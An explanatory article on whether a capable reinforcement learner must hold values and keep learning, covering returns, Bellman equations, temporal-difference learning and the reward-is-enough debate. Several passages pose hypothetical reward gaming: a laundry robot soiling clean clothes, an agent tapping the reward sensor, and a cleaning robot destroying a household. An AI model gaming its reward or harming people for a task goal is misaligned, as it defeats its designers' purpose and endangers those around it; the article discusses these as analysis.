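# Whether a capable reinforcement learner must value every sensation and action and keep adjusting its behaviour

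## Reward, value and policy in a reinforcement learner

On one view, a capable reinforcement learner must attach an internal value to everything it senses and does, and must keep changing its behaviour in response to reward for as long as it acts.

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Without being shown the right action, the system acts, receives a number that grades the result, and changes its behaviour to collect higher numbers in future. The name comes from research on animals, where reinforcement, as Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, is an event that makes an animal more likely to repeat a response in the same situation. Computer scientists adopted the vocabulary and gave "reward" and "value" exact meanings, which differ from each other and from everyday usage. Much of the argument over the claim depends on those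 meanings.

### Observation, action and reward

Researchers call the learner the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which is its input at that moment, and takes an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, always a single number, along with the next observation. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore give an example in *Reinforcement Learning*: in situation 65, the agent takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 and moves to situation 15. Later it takes action 2 in situation 65 again, but receives a reward of 5 and moves to situation 44. Because results depend partly on chance, the theory uses averages over possible outcomes.

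Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, count as environment anything the agent cannot change at will. The environment therefore includes a robot's motors, an animal's muscles, and the machinery that computes the reward, even when that machinery is inside the animal's body. In one of his diagrams, Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, instead has the agent compute its own reward by comparing its internal state with a goal. The mathematics is the same either way. The term "action" is also flexible. Sutton and Barto's examples range from the voltage on a robot's motor to the decision to go to graduate school, and they allow purely mental actions such as choosing where to direct attention.

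The discussion from here on uses one small example. A tone sounds. If the agent presses a lever, a light comes on. If it presses again while the light is on, it gets food, which counts as a reward of 1, and the trial ends. The agent can also wait, which changes nothing. All other rewards are 0.

In this example the agent can always tell which state it is in, because the light is either on or off. If the bulb burns out and the tone sounds throughout, the agent hears the same tone and sees the same dark room before and after the first press, even though food is two presses away before it and one press away after it. These are different states with the same observation, because a state, in the technical sense, includes everything about the past that affects the future. Murphy gives the example of a robot in a maze that sees a door, when many places in the maze have doors and each requires a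 different move. Such an agent needs memory, either a record of its last few observations or an internal summary that it updates at every step.

In reinforcement learning theory, values belong to states and to actions taken in states. So "a value for everything it senses" is imprecise, since the same sensation can occur in two states with different values.

### The return and the discount

What the agent is supposed to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Usually later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the return is

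G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the one after, and so on. The example uses γ = 0.9. Food that arrives with the next action is then worth 1, food one step later 0.9, and food two steps later 0.81.

Without discounting, an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step forever would have an infinite return; with γ = 0.9, the return is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Discounting also makes rewards worth less the later they come. If γ were 1 in the lever example, the agent could wait an hour before each press and lose nothing, since the food would still count for 1. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, lists three readings of the discount: the agent really does care less about distant rewards; the task has a fixed chance, 1 − γ, of ending at each step; or the discount is only a way to make learning less noisy.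 He thinks the third best fits the common practice of training agents with a discount and then evaluating them without one.

The choice of how to add up future rewards can change which action is best. Kaelbling and colleagues construct a small environment in which the agent chooses once, at the start, among three paths. If only the next five steps count, the first path is best, with a total reward of 6 against 0 for the other two. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second path is best, at 59.0 against 58.5 for the third and 16.2 for the first. If the measure is the long-run average reward per step, the third is best. The environment and its rewards are the same in all three cases. Values therefore depend on how future rewards are added up, which a designer usually decides in an artificial system.

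### State values, action values and advantages

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Sutton and Barto point out that the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour, so a learner does not strictly need to value sensations or actions at the moment it acts.

The value of a state, V(s), is the return expected from that state if the agent follows its policy from then on. If the policy is always to press, the next press with the light on brings the food, so V(light) = 1. From the tone, the first press brings no reward and leads to the light, so V(tone) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

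The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return expected if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. Pressing has the values just given, 1 under the light and 0.9 at the tone. Waiting wastes a step and leaves the agent where it was:

Q(light, wait) = 0 + 0.9 × V(light) = 0.9

Q(tone, wait) = 0 + 0.9 × V(tone) = 0.81

The tone carries no reward, but it has a value of 0.9 because of what follows it. Reward and value also differ in a gridworld from Sutton and Barto's book. An agent moves at random over a five-by-five grid and receives a reward of -1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving one square gives a reward of 10 but puts the agent beside the edge, so the square's value is only 8.8. Leaving another gives a reward of 5 and puts the agent somewhere safer, with a fair chance of reaching a rewarding square again, so its value is 5.3.

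The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour in the same state. For the agent that always presses, pressing has an advantage of 0 because it is the agent's only behaviour, and waiting has an advantage of −0.1 under the light and −0.09 at the tone. For an agent that tosses a coin between pressing and waiting, V(light) is about 0.91, V(tone) is about 0.74, and pressing under the light has an advantage of about +0.09. The tone, the lever and the food are the same for both agents. A state's value depends on the policy, so the value of an unchanged sensation can change when the policy does.

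### The Bellman equation

The calculations above all used the same trick, which was to take the reward for one step and add the discounted value of wherever that step leads. Written generally, this is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over the agent's choices and the environment's chance outcomes. The equation for the best possible policy takes the maximum over actions instead of averaging over them. In the example, always pressing is the best policy, so the same numbers satisfy both equations.

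Under the usual discounted set-up, the equation has exactly one solution for a given policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states this for both V and Q. So once the environment, the way of computing the return and the policy are fixed, every state has a value, and so does every action in every state. But this is a fact about the agent and its environment together. A crude device wired to press the lever whenever a tone sounds also has V(tone) = 0.9, though it contains no such number. If "having values" meant only this, the first half of the claim would be true by definition and of little interest.

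Agents have a good reason to estimate these numbers. Barto notes that an agent with the correct Q for the best policy can act perfectly by picking the action with the largest number, without looking ahead. With V alone, it has to know where each action leads, but it needs to look only one step ahead because the value of the next state already accounts for everything after it.

### Learning from the temporal-difference error

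An agent that has never met the lever does not know that the tone is worth 0.9. It has to estimate, and the best-known way of doing so uses the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation. After each step the agent computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V now stands for the agent's current estimates. This is the temporal-difference error. The agent then moves its estimate for the state it has just left by a fraction α of the error, called the step size:

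V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose the agent has learned that V(light) = 1 but still has V(tone) = 0. The tone sounds, the agent presses, and the light comes on. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. With a step size of 0.5, V(tone) rises from 0 to 0.45. No food arrived on that step, but the agent raised V(tone) based on its estimate of V(light). If that estimate had been wrong, the mistake would have carried over into V(tone).

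With the same step size of 0.5, an agent that starts with both estimates at 0 and presses every time goes through the following sequence.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the food arrives | V(tone) afterwards | V(light) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.125 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

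On the first trial the only error comes with the food, but by the third the larger error comes with the light. Jensen describes this backward movement of the error from the reward to the events that predict it, a pattern also seen in recordings of dopamine neurons.

As the trials continue, the estimates approach 1 and 0.9, and the errors and updates shrink towards zero. When outcomes are partly random, individual errors persist, but they average out to zero once the estimates are right. The rule therefore stops changing the estimates on average, provided the environment stays the same.

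The same method works for action values. After each step the agent compares Q(s, a) with the reward plus the discounted Q of an action in the next state. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate. Sutton and Barto compare the two algorithms on a task where the agent must cross a grid beside a cliff, with a penalty of 100 for falling off, and moves at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning learns the values of the ideal path, which runs along the edge, so the agent's random moves sometimes make it fall. Sarsa's values take the random moves into account, so its agent learns a longer, safer route and collects more reward during training.

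Q-learning provably finds the correct values if the step size shrinks suitably and the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever. An agent can do well without this guarantee, so the conditions for it don't establish that a capable learner must value everything and keep adjusting forever. As Barto observes, the aim is to collect as much reward as possible along the way, which doesn't necessarily require the right action in states the agent never visits.

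In their book, Sutton and Barto write that values must be "estimated and re-estimated" over an agent's entire lifetime, and that the central role of value estimation is arguably the most important lesson of six decades of research. But on the next page they add that estimating values is "not strictly necessary" for solving reinforcement learning problems. Murphy's table of popular methods includes the policy-gradient method REINFORCE, which learns a policy and no value function.

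### Adding a constant to every reward

Whether adding a constant c to every reward matters depends on whether the task ends. Sutton and Barto leave both cases as exercises.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to the reward at every step does not change what the agent does. Every return grows by c + γc + γ²c + …, which is c/(1 − γ), or 10c when γ = 0.9. If the tone in the lever example starts again after each helping of food, V(light) is about 5.26 and V(tone) about 4.74. With c = 1 they become 15.26 and 14.74, and with c = −10 they become −94.74 and −95.26. Each action value shifts by the same amount, so the differences between actions stay the same and the agent keeps pressing the lever as before. In such a task, whether a sensation's value is positive or negative means nothing on its own, because only the differences between values affect behaviour.

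In a task that ends, the agent stops receiving the bonus c at the end. An agent with n steps left gains c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), and since its choices affect n, they also affect how much of the bonus it collects. In the original version, where food ends the trial, suppose c = 1. Pressing under the light now earns 2 and finishes the trial, while waiting forever earns 1 at every step, for a return of 10. The best policy is therefore never to touch the lever. For any c, waiting forever is worth 10c and pressing under the light is worth 1 + c, so waiting is better whenever c exceeds 1/9. Designers use the opposite effect when they give a maze-running robot a reward of −1 for every step it spends inside, so that it has a reason to get out quickly.

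## What the claim says and what it does not say

The claim that a capable reinforcement learner must value everything it senses and does, and must keep adjusting its behaviour, combines four separate claims:

- The agent has values.
- Those values cover every sensation and every action.
- The agent never stops adjusting its behaviour in response to reward.
- No agent could be capable without all of this.

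An agent could have values for only the few situations that matter to its task, or it could have a value for every situation and have finished learning. Even if researchers found complete values and endless learning in every existing capable agent, they still wouldn't know whether an agent could be capable without them.

### What "has values" can mean

In the weakest sense, an agent has values if an observer can ascribe them to it from its behaviour. The device wired to press the lever has only these as-if values.

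In a stronger sense, an agent has values if it contains a quantity that estimates the return and influences what the agent does or learns. An agent can use these stored values when it makes decisions or when it learns. For example, one agent might look up 1 for pressing and 0.9 for waiting, and press because 1 is larger. Another might use its estimates only during learning, to work out whether an action turned out better than expected and should become more likely. When this second agent acts, it consults only its action probabilities. Deleting the stored values after training would therefore leave its behaviour unchanged, but the first agent would have no basis for choosing.

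Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, makes the same distinction between a decision phase and a learning phase. He argues that people compare very different things, such as food, money and safety, on a single internal scale. Critics object that some learning algorithms adjust action probabilities directly, and he replies that even these use value during learning. For Sripada, the scale must represent how much better one option is than another, not just their order. An agent that only ranks apples above pears doesn't have value in this sense. Neither does an agent that follows condition-action rules ("if the tone sounds, press"), or one that repeats each action as often as it has in the past.

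Economists usually work with as-if values. In expected utility theory, they start from a person's choices and, if the choices are consistent enough, construct a utility function that summarises them, leaving open what happens in the person's head. Sripada calls these values formal and contrasts them with mechanistic values, which are quantities in the head that cause choices.

Mechanistic value can exist without formal value. Suppose people like two job candidates about equally, Anna for her personality and Ben for his work ethic. When a third candidate very similar to Anna applies, people choose Anna much less often but Ben about as often as before. Sripada accepts that such choices violate the consistency conditions of expected utility theory, but a model of the mechanism, multi-attribute decision field theory, can still explain them. In this model, a person's attention moves at random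 between personality and work ethic, and the person adds up each candidate's advantages until one total reaches a threshold. While attention is on work ethic, only Ben gains. While it is on personality, Anna and the newcomer both gain, so they split the wins that used to go to Anna. The consistency of an agent's choices therefore doesn't show whether it has stored values, which is also true of the wired device and its perfectly consistent presses.

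Sripada also separates the values of options from the values of competing systems. Suppose one system in the brain estimates that option A is worth 12 and option B is worth 4, while another system, which stores only recommended actions, recommends B. The brain cannot weigh 12 and 4 against a bare recommendation. On Sripada's account, it can instead value each system by how accurate, fast and effortless that system has been. The person then has a value for following a system, but not necessarily for the action it recommends.

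Sripada is a committed defender of internal values, but he doesn't hold that they cover every option a person chooses between. He counts choices made by rules of thumb as an important exception. A shopper might rule out every car without enough seats, then every remaining car without a good safety rating, and so on until one car is left. The shopper never works out an overall value for any car, although experience may have taught the shopper what this shortcut is worth.

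### What "must" can mean

If "must" expresses logical necessity, the claim means that a capable agent without values is a contradiction, like a married bachelor. A single coherent description of such an agent would refute the claim in this sense, even if nobody could ever build one.

"Must" can also express strong practical pressure. On this reading, an agent without values is possible, but it would need far too much memory, time or luck to compete. A counterexample then has to be an agent that performs well and that engineers could build or evolution could produce.

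"Must" can also express a regularity, meaning that every capable agent known so far has values and keeps learning. One known exception is enough to refute this. Even if it holds, it provides little evidence about agents of a new design.

Sripada says explicitly that his view is empirical and could turn out to be false. One of his arguments, which he calls the "How else?" argument, is that without a common scale it is prohibitively complex to encode how a person trades off even two goods, and harder still to update the trade-offs when a good changes. As a rough illustration, an agent that stores a separate exchange rate for every pair among 20 goods needs 190 rates, while an agent with a common scale needs only 20 values. If a food stops being nourishing, the first agent has to correct 19 rates and the second has to correct one value. This is a good reason to expect common scales in agents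 that trade off many goods, but a weaker reason to expect them in an agent with one task and a few actions.

Valence is the positive or negative side of an emotion, desire or bodily feeling, such as the unpleasantness of pain. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) reports that researchers take it to be common to all organisms capable of evaluative learning, which includes almost all living creatures, even snails. This is an example of a regularity, but it is partly true by definition. Evaluative learning means learning how good or bad things are, so an animal that learned in some other way wouldn't count as an exception.

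### Authors who come near the claim

The best-known related argument is in *Reward is enough*, a paper by four researchers at the AI company DeepMind (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They propose that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places, so its perception, motor control, memory and social intelligence all serve one goal. The researchers also conjecture that a powerful enough reinforcement learner, placed in a rich enough environment, would develop general intelligence.

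Silver and colleagues come closest to the claim when they discuss adjustment. A long-lived agent in a complex world meets more situations than anyone could prepare it for. An early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might have faced locusts, war or blindness, and no brain could hold ready-made knowledge for all these lives. They conclude that such an agent needs the ability to "fully and continually adapt its behaviour to new experiences", and that reinforcement learners may be the only feasible solution.

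The argument is based on practical pressure. The researchers don't guarantee how quickly such agents learn, and they accept that environments could be constructed in which learning fails. They also allow for innate knowledge, since a new-born gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn.

The paper takes no position on internal values. It "does not delve into the nature of the agent", which it defines as a system that selects actions given its history of observations and actions. The agent might maximise reward directly, by improving its policy, or indirectly, for instance by learning to predict values. The paper mentions that many learning methods associate features of observations with future reward, but it doesn't claim that all capable agents must do this.

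The main hypothesis of Silver and colleagues is that maximising reward is sufficient for intelligence, while the claim is that values and endless adjustment are necessary for it. If an hour of practice a day is enough to learn the piano, it doesn't follow that nobody can learn with less. Similarly, even a proof of the hypothesis would not settle whether a capable agent needs stored values.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) comes closer to the part of the claim about values. Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. Benefiting requires thinking of feasible actions and "assessing and assigning value to the current state". Chen argues that an agent that can't value its current state can't tell whether it is better adapted than before or closer to its goal. Under a definition without this requirement,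 viruses, bacteria and plants might count as intelligent. Chen adds that a subject who has thought of a dozen possible actions must evaluate all of them to choose the best.

This goes further than anything in *Reward is enough*, but it covers only the current state and the actions the agent has thought of. It is also part of a definition, so Chen would not call an agent without values "intelligent", though the agent might still win every game it played. The lever-pressing device can't tell whether its situation has improved, but it gets the food as quickly as any agent could.

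Chen does not make reward central either. He rejects reward maximisation as a definition of intelligence, partly because a laundry robot rewarded for washing dirty clothes might soil clean ones to wash them again. He mentions, as one difference between people and machines, that the human brain keeps updating how important its various rewards are, whereas many current AI agents fix this during training and then repeat what they learned.

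### Objections to the reward-is-enough hypothesis

In the TechTalks essay *Building artificial intelligence*, Roitblat argues that the case for the hypothesis is circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. Roitblat compares them to the character in Molière who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

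*Reward is enough* itself contains the best reply to the charge of circularity. Silver and colleagues grant that for any behaviour someone could design a reward to produce it, for instance by rewarding grammatical sentences. Their hypothesis is much stronger, because it says that the same abilities arise from simple rewards that don't refer to them. An agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. The hypothesis isn't circular, because it could be false: the pebble collector might never learn to talk, however long it trained. Roitblat is right, though, that the paper offers little evidence for it beyond games and simple robotics.

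Roitblat's other objection is that reward only selects among actions that are already available. A mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat, because those actions aren't available to it. In artificial systems, the designers supply the actions. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, started with the rules, a way of representing the board, a list of possible moves and a method for searching them. Its designers had nevertheless described it as learning from a blank slate. Roitblat finds a similar contribution in the classic experiments on animals. Pigeons peck at a lit key in a dark box even without a reward, so the experimenters had unknowingly chosen a response that the birds were already inclined to make.

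He is right about AlphaZero, but his objection is weaker against *Reward is enough*, which allows for prior knowledge. Selecting from a fixed set of actions can also produce something new. AlphaZero makes only moves that its designers' rules allow, yet it discovered opening sequences that Go players hadn't used. He is still right that an agent's learning depends on its representations as well as on its reward. This limits what "everything it senses" can mean. AlphaZero can't have a value for the noise in the tournament hall, because its designers gave it no input for noise.

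*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) begins with another example from the DeepMind paper. Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness, and argue that it would have to develop perception, memory, language and enough social skill to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov answers that the robot could instead destroy the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, a human has to tell the robot beforehand what it must not do, and the robot can't safely learn such rules by trial and error.

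The example is a strong objection to building robots with simple rewards, but it only partly succeeds against the hypothesis, because a robot that could get rid of an entire household would be very capable. The example does undermine the statement that a reward for cleanliness must produce the particular abilities on the list, since a robot would need less social skill to get rid of children than to persuade them to tidy up.

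Glukhov also argues that real agents pursue several goals at once and that these goals have no common unit. A web-building spider would gain something from better eyesight, but eyesight takes resources to maintain, and he sees no single reward that settles the trade-off. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can represent a weighted combination of goals, though researchers still dispute whether it can represent every goal.

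Glukhov's examples from economics raise a different problem. The typical innovator can expect little or no financial gain, and many criminals would earn more in legal work, yet people keep choosing innovation and crime. One could save the theory by counting a sense of calling as part of the innovator's reward. Glukhov replies that it then becomes impossible to say what innovators maximise, or how they know they are maximising it. As-if values have the same problem, because if an observer may add whatever rewards fit the behaviour, every agent has as-if values and the first part of the claim is trivially true.

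Finally, Glukhov sees the hypothesis as a revival of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by an individual's history of stimuli and rewards. Silver and colleagues had anticipated this objection and pointed out that their agents can build and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that even radical behaviourists didn't deny internal states and only treated them as secondary. Whoever is right about the history, *Reward is enough* resembles behaviourism in being a theory of how rewards lead to behaviour. It is compatible with many accounts of what goes on inside an agent, so it gives little support to a claim about internal values.

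### Value and reward

A reinforcement learner need not perceive its reward, although in everyday speech a reward is something that the recipient notices and likes. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin considers a feedforward network, which passes its input through layers to an output and keeps no memory. The network processes an observation and produces an action, and the training procedure then uses the reward to change the network's weights. The reward therefore makes no difference to how the network processed that observation. Later observations pass through slightly different weights, but the network never receives the reward as an input.

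Some systems receive reward as an input. In algorithm distillation, for example, a network takes in a record of past observations, actions and rewards, and can choose its next action based on which earlier ones were rewarded. Whether an agent "responds to reward" therefore depends on its design. For a feedforward network that does not receive reward as an input, it is more accurate to say that the training procedure responds to the reward by changing the network.

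Training an agent with reward also does not guarantee that it wants reward. This is the central argument of *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), which holds that reward shapes the computations inside a network, but the trained network does not necessarily pursue reward. Turner defines an agent that pursues reward as one that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would choose reward and no pizza over pizza and no reward. The definition concerns only behaviour, so an agent could meet it without containing any representation of reward.

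Suppose the lever box has a sensor in the food tray that sends the reward of 1, and the agent discovers that it can set off the sensor with its paw. An agent that pursues reward will keep tapping the sensor and ignore the food, while one that pursues food will keep pressing the lever. During training, before either discovered the trick, both could have behaved the same way and received the same rewards.

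Turner later specified that his argument is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly and don't learn a model of the environment. How far it extends beyond them is disputed. According to the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. His argument is strongest for agents that plan, because an agent that predicts the reward of each possible course of action and picks the highest is pursuing predicted reward by construction. If a network has only learned which actions to favour, researchers have to run experiments to find out what it pursues.

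When Turner denies that agents will "value" reward, he means that they won't want it for its own sake. An agent can store accurate estimates of its future reward without wanting reward in this sense, because it may use the estimates only for learning. An agent could also want food, and be good at getting it, without storing any such estimates.

### Value and pleasure

Valence, as Carruthers describes it, serves many of the same functions as value in reinforcement learning. People who are planning something imagine the possible outcomes, respond to each with some degree of positive or negative valence, and generally choose the one with the most positive valence. When an outcome is more pleasant than expected, the brain raises the value it attaches to outcomes of that sort, and when it is less pleasant, the brain lowers that value. This resembles learning from the temporal-difference error.

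Philosophers disagree about what valence is. On one theory, which Carruthers defends, it represents something as good or bad, and on another it is a kind of command, "more of this!" or "less of this!". The command theory would fit an agent that has urges but no evaluations, so the dispute matters to anyone who wants to infer values from feelings.

There are also reasons not to equate value with felt pleasure. Carruthers argues that valence need not be conscious, because it can attach to an unconscious state and help bring that state to consciousness. Pleasure and displeasure also differ in kind. The brain processes positive and negative valence in largely separate networks, and Carruthers denies that they lie on one dimension with a midpoint. A reinforcement learner's values do lie on one dimension, and their sign is arbitrary in a task that never ends. If negative values were unpleasant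 feelings, the designer could make such an agent miserable by subtracting a large enough constant from every reward.

Butlin asks when a state in an AI system might count as a pleasant or unpleasant experience. He suggests that the state must pick out something current or imagined, such as a situation or an action, and motivate the system to pursue or avoid it. It probably also has to feed into further processing, and the system has to be conscious. A deep Q-network, which outputs a value for each available action, fits these conditions poorly. Its action values are the end product of evaluation, so he compares them to feelings of motivation. He considers the value network of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, a better candidate because its evaluations of possible future positions influence which move the program chooses. This leaves open whether anything in AlphaGo is conscious.

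Sripada avoids these difficulties by defining value only by its role in decisions. He thinks value probably has rich connections with pleasure and pain in people, but that these connections are too complex and context-dependent to build into the definition. Under his definition, showing that every capable learner has values would not show whether any of them feels anything.

### A thermostat, a lookup table and a chess program

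How the claim applies to three simple devices depends on which reading is used. One is a chess program like AlphaZero, with a value network and a search, that has finished training.

| | Thermostat | Lookup table | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| As-if values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stored values used at decision time | No | No | Yes |
| Stored values used at learning time | No | No | Only during training |
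| Still learning | No | No | No |

A thermostat set to 20 degrees follows a rule that turns the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. An observer can say that it values 20 degrees, but that number is a target, not an estimate of any return. What the thermostat does also changes with the temperature, so it would satisfy "keeps adjusting its behaviour" if the phrase meant only that. The third part of the claim has to mean that experience of reward keeps changing the policy, and nothing changes the thermostat's rule.

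A lookup table lists an action for every situation. For the lever box, it needs two rows, one for the tone and one for the light, and both contain "press". No agent can do better at this task, so stored values and learning are not logically necessary for perfect performance.

The point also applies to more complicated tasks. If the table has one row for every possible history of observations, including rewards, it can copy any learner's behaviour exactly for any limited stretch of time. It can reproduce even the learner's mistakes and improvement, because early and late histories have different rows. Behaviour can therefore improve with experience even though the rule producing it stays fixed. Something similar happens in what researchers call in-context learning, when a language model with frozen weights picks up a new task from examples in its input.

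Most of these lookup tables would be too large to build. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different histories after a hundred observations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Silver and colleagues exclude such agents by requiring an agent to fit within limited memory and computing power. Someone would also have to fill in the rows. If the designers do this by calculating the value of every action and writing down the best one, they have still used values during learning, but outside the agent. The lookup table is a logical counterexample to the claim, but it does not weaken the argument from practical pressure.

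During training, the chess program received a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 on every move before the end. Now it receives no reward and its weights are fixed, but before each move it still searches through possible continuations, and its value network estimates how good the resulting positions are. Butlin makes this observation about AlphaGo, which can evaluate positions during play without reward or learning. The chess program has values in the strongest sense, because its estimates cause its choices. But it evaluates only the positions that come up in its search, a tiny fraction of those possible in chess.

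Suppose an engineer removes the search and the value network, and has the program play the move its policy rates most probable. The altered program is a product of the same training and rewards, but it no longer uses values at decision time. It would probably play worse, since it can't look ahead. An experiment could measure how much worse, which would show how strong the practical pressure is to use values at decision time in chess.

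Neither version learns from its games. If a program can play better than any human after it has stopped learning, then not every capable agent keeps adjusting its policy. Silver and colleagues could accept this without giving up their argument, because their argument concerns worlds where an agent encounters more than its designers can foresee, whereas the rules of chess never change.

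## Whether consistent behaviour implies values for everything

The wired device and the lookup table have values only in the sense that an observer can ascribe values to them. An argument from decision theory seems to establish more. According to this argument, a capable agent must have consistent preferences, and consistent preferences amount to a utility for every possible outcome. Under one further condition, these utilities break down into rewards for single steps, which give every state and action a value. Most steps in the argument are theorems, which makes it the strongest formal case for the claim that a capable agent values everything it senses and does.

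### From preferences to utilities

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with probabilities, such as "coffee with probability 0.7, otherwise water". The theorem rests on four axioms, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply to reinforcement learning:

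- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: the agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when it likes "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "B with probability p, otherwise C".
- Continuity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

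An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. We can give coffee a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. By continuity, there is some lottery between coffee and water that the agent likes exactly as much as a guaranteed cup of tea. If that lottery gives a 0.7 probability of coffee, tea has a utility of 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a temperature scale.

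The theorem shows that such numbers exist, but not that the agent calculates them or uses them to choose. They are therefore values in what Sripada calls the formal sense.

### From utilities to rewards

For Bowling and colleagues, the outcomes are histories, meaning whole sequences of observations and actions. A utility for each history doesn't by itself give a number for each sensation or action. They aimed to settle the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward. That hypothesis is about goals, unlike the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which is about intelligence.

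One way to turn utilities into rewards is to define each step's reward as the amount by which the step raises the utility of the history so far. This always works, but the reward then depends on the entire past, and calculating it may require remembering all of it. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. To get one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

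Under the axiom, putting the same step before two possible futures multiplies their difference in value by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step but not on the futures. An earlier step can therefore weaken a preference about what comes later but never reverse it. In the lever example, food on the next step is better than no food by 1, and adding a wait before both futures reduces the difference to 0.9.

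Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t is a pair of one observation and one action, and h is the history that follows. Of all the results in this area, this comes closest to the claim, because r assigns a number to every pair of observation and action. Nearly all of these numbers may be 0, as they are in the lever example. With the rewards and discounts fixed, the Bellman equation then gives a value to every state and action under any policy.

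However, the theorem starts from preferences, not behaviour. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people's choices often violate the axioms, and Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. If so, those violations don't refute the theorem, but watching a capable agent also isn't enough to show that the theorem applies to it. Nor do the preferences have to be the agent's own. In another version of the result, a designer has the preferences and sends the agent a reward, possibly based on things the agent can't observe, so the designer could do all the valuing.

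### The ease of ascribing values

If an observer may choose any reward, they can find one that fits any behaviour, so finding a fit is weak evidence of what the agent values. For example, if the reward is 0 everywhere, every policy has a return of 0, so every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell pointed this out in 2000 in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which deals with inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour.

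Even without the zero reward, an observer can find a reward that explains the behaviour of any agent that always takes the same action in the same state. For example, if an agent in the lever box only ever waits, the observer can suppose that it receives a reward of 1 for waiting and 0 for pressing. Both states then have a value of 10, and waiting is the best policy. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that it may be possible to fit a utility function and a set of beliefs even to an agent that acts purely at random, although such an agent doesn't have to learn anything about the world.

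An observer's claim about what reward an agent pursues can be wrong only if the observer limits in advance what the reward may depend on. If only food counts, and more is better, an agent that waits forever is making a mistake. Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the possibilities. If an experimenter moves the food to a different lever and the agent follows it, a liking for the original lever no longer explains its behaviour. The observer can then be right or wrong about what the agent pursues, but still doesn't know whether the agent estimates its future reward.

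### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A designer can reward an agent for whatever it does, but this works for only one policy at a time. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express some tasks with several acceptable policies. In one example, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction but may choose which. Four policies are acceptable (always left, right, up or down), and no Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy.

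A smaller example shows why. An agent walks through room 1 and then room 2, and in each room it turns left or right. The task is to make the same choice in both rooms. Let a and b be the rewards for left and right in room 1, and let c and d be the discounted rewards for left and right in room 2. The returns are:

| Room 1 | Room 2 | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | a + c |
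| Right | Right | Yes | b + d |
| Left | Right | No | a + d |
| Right | Left | No | b + c |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both be better than the unacceptable ones. If the designer makes both acceptable policies optimal, all four policies have the same return.

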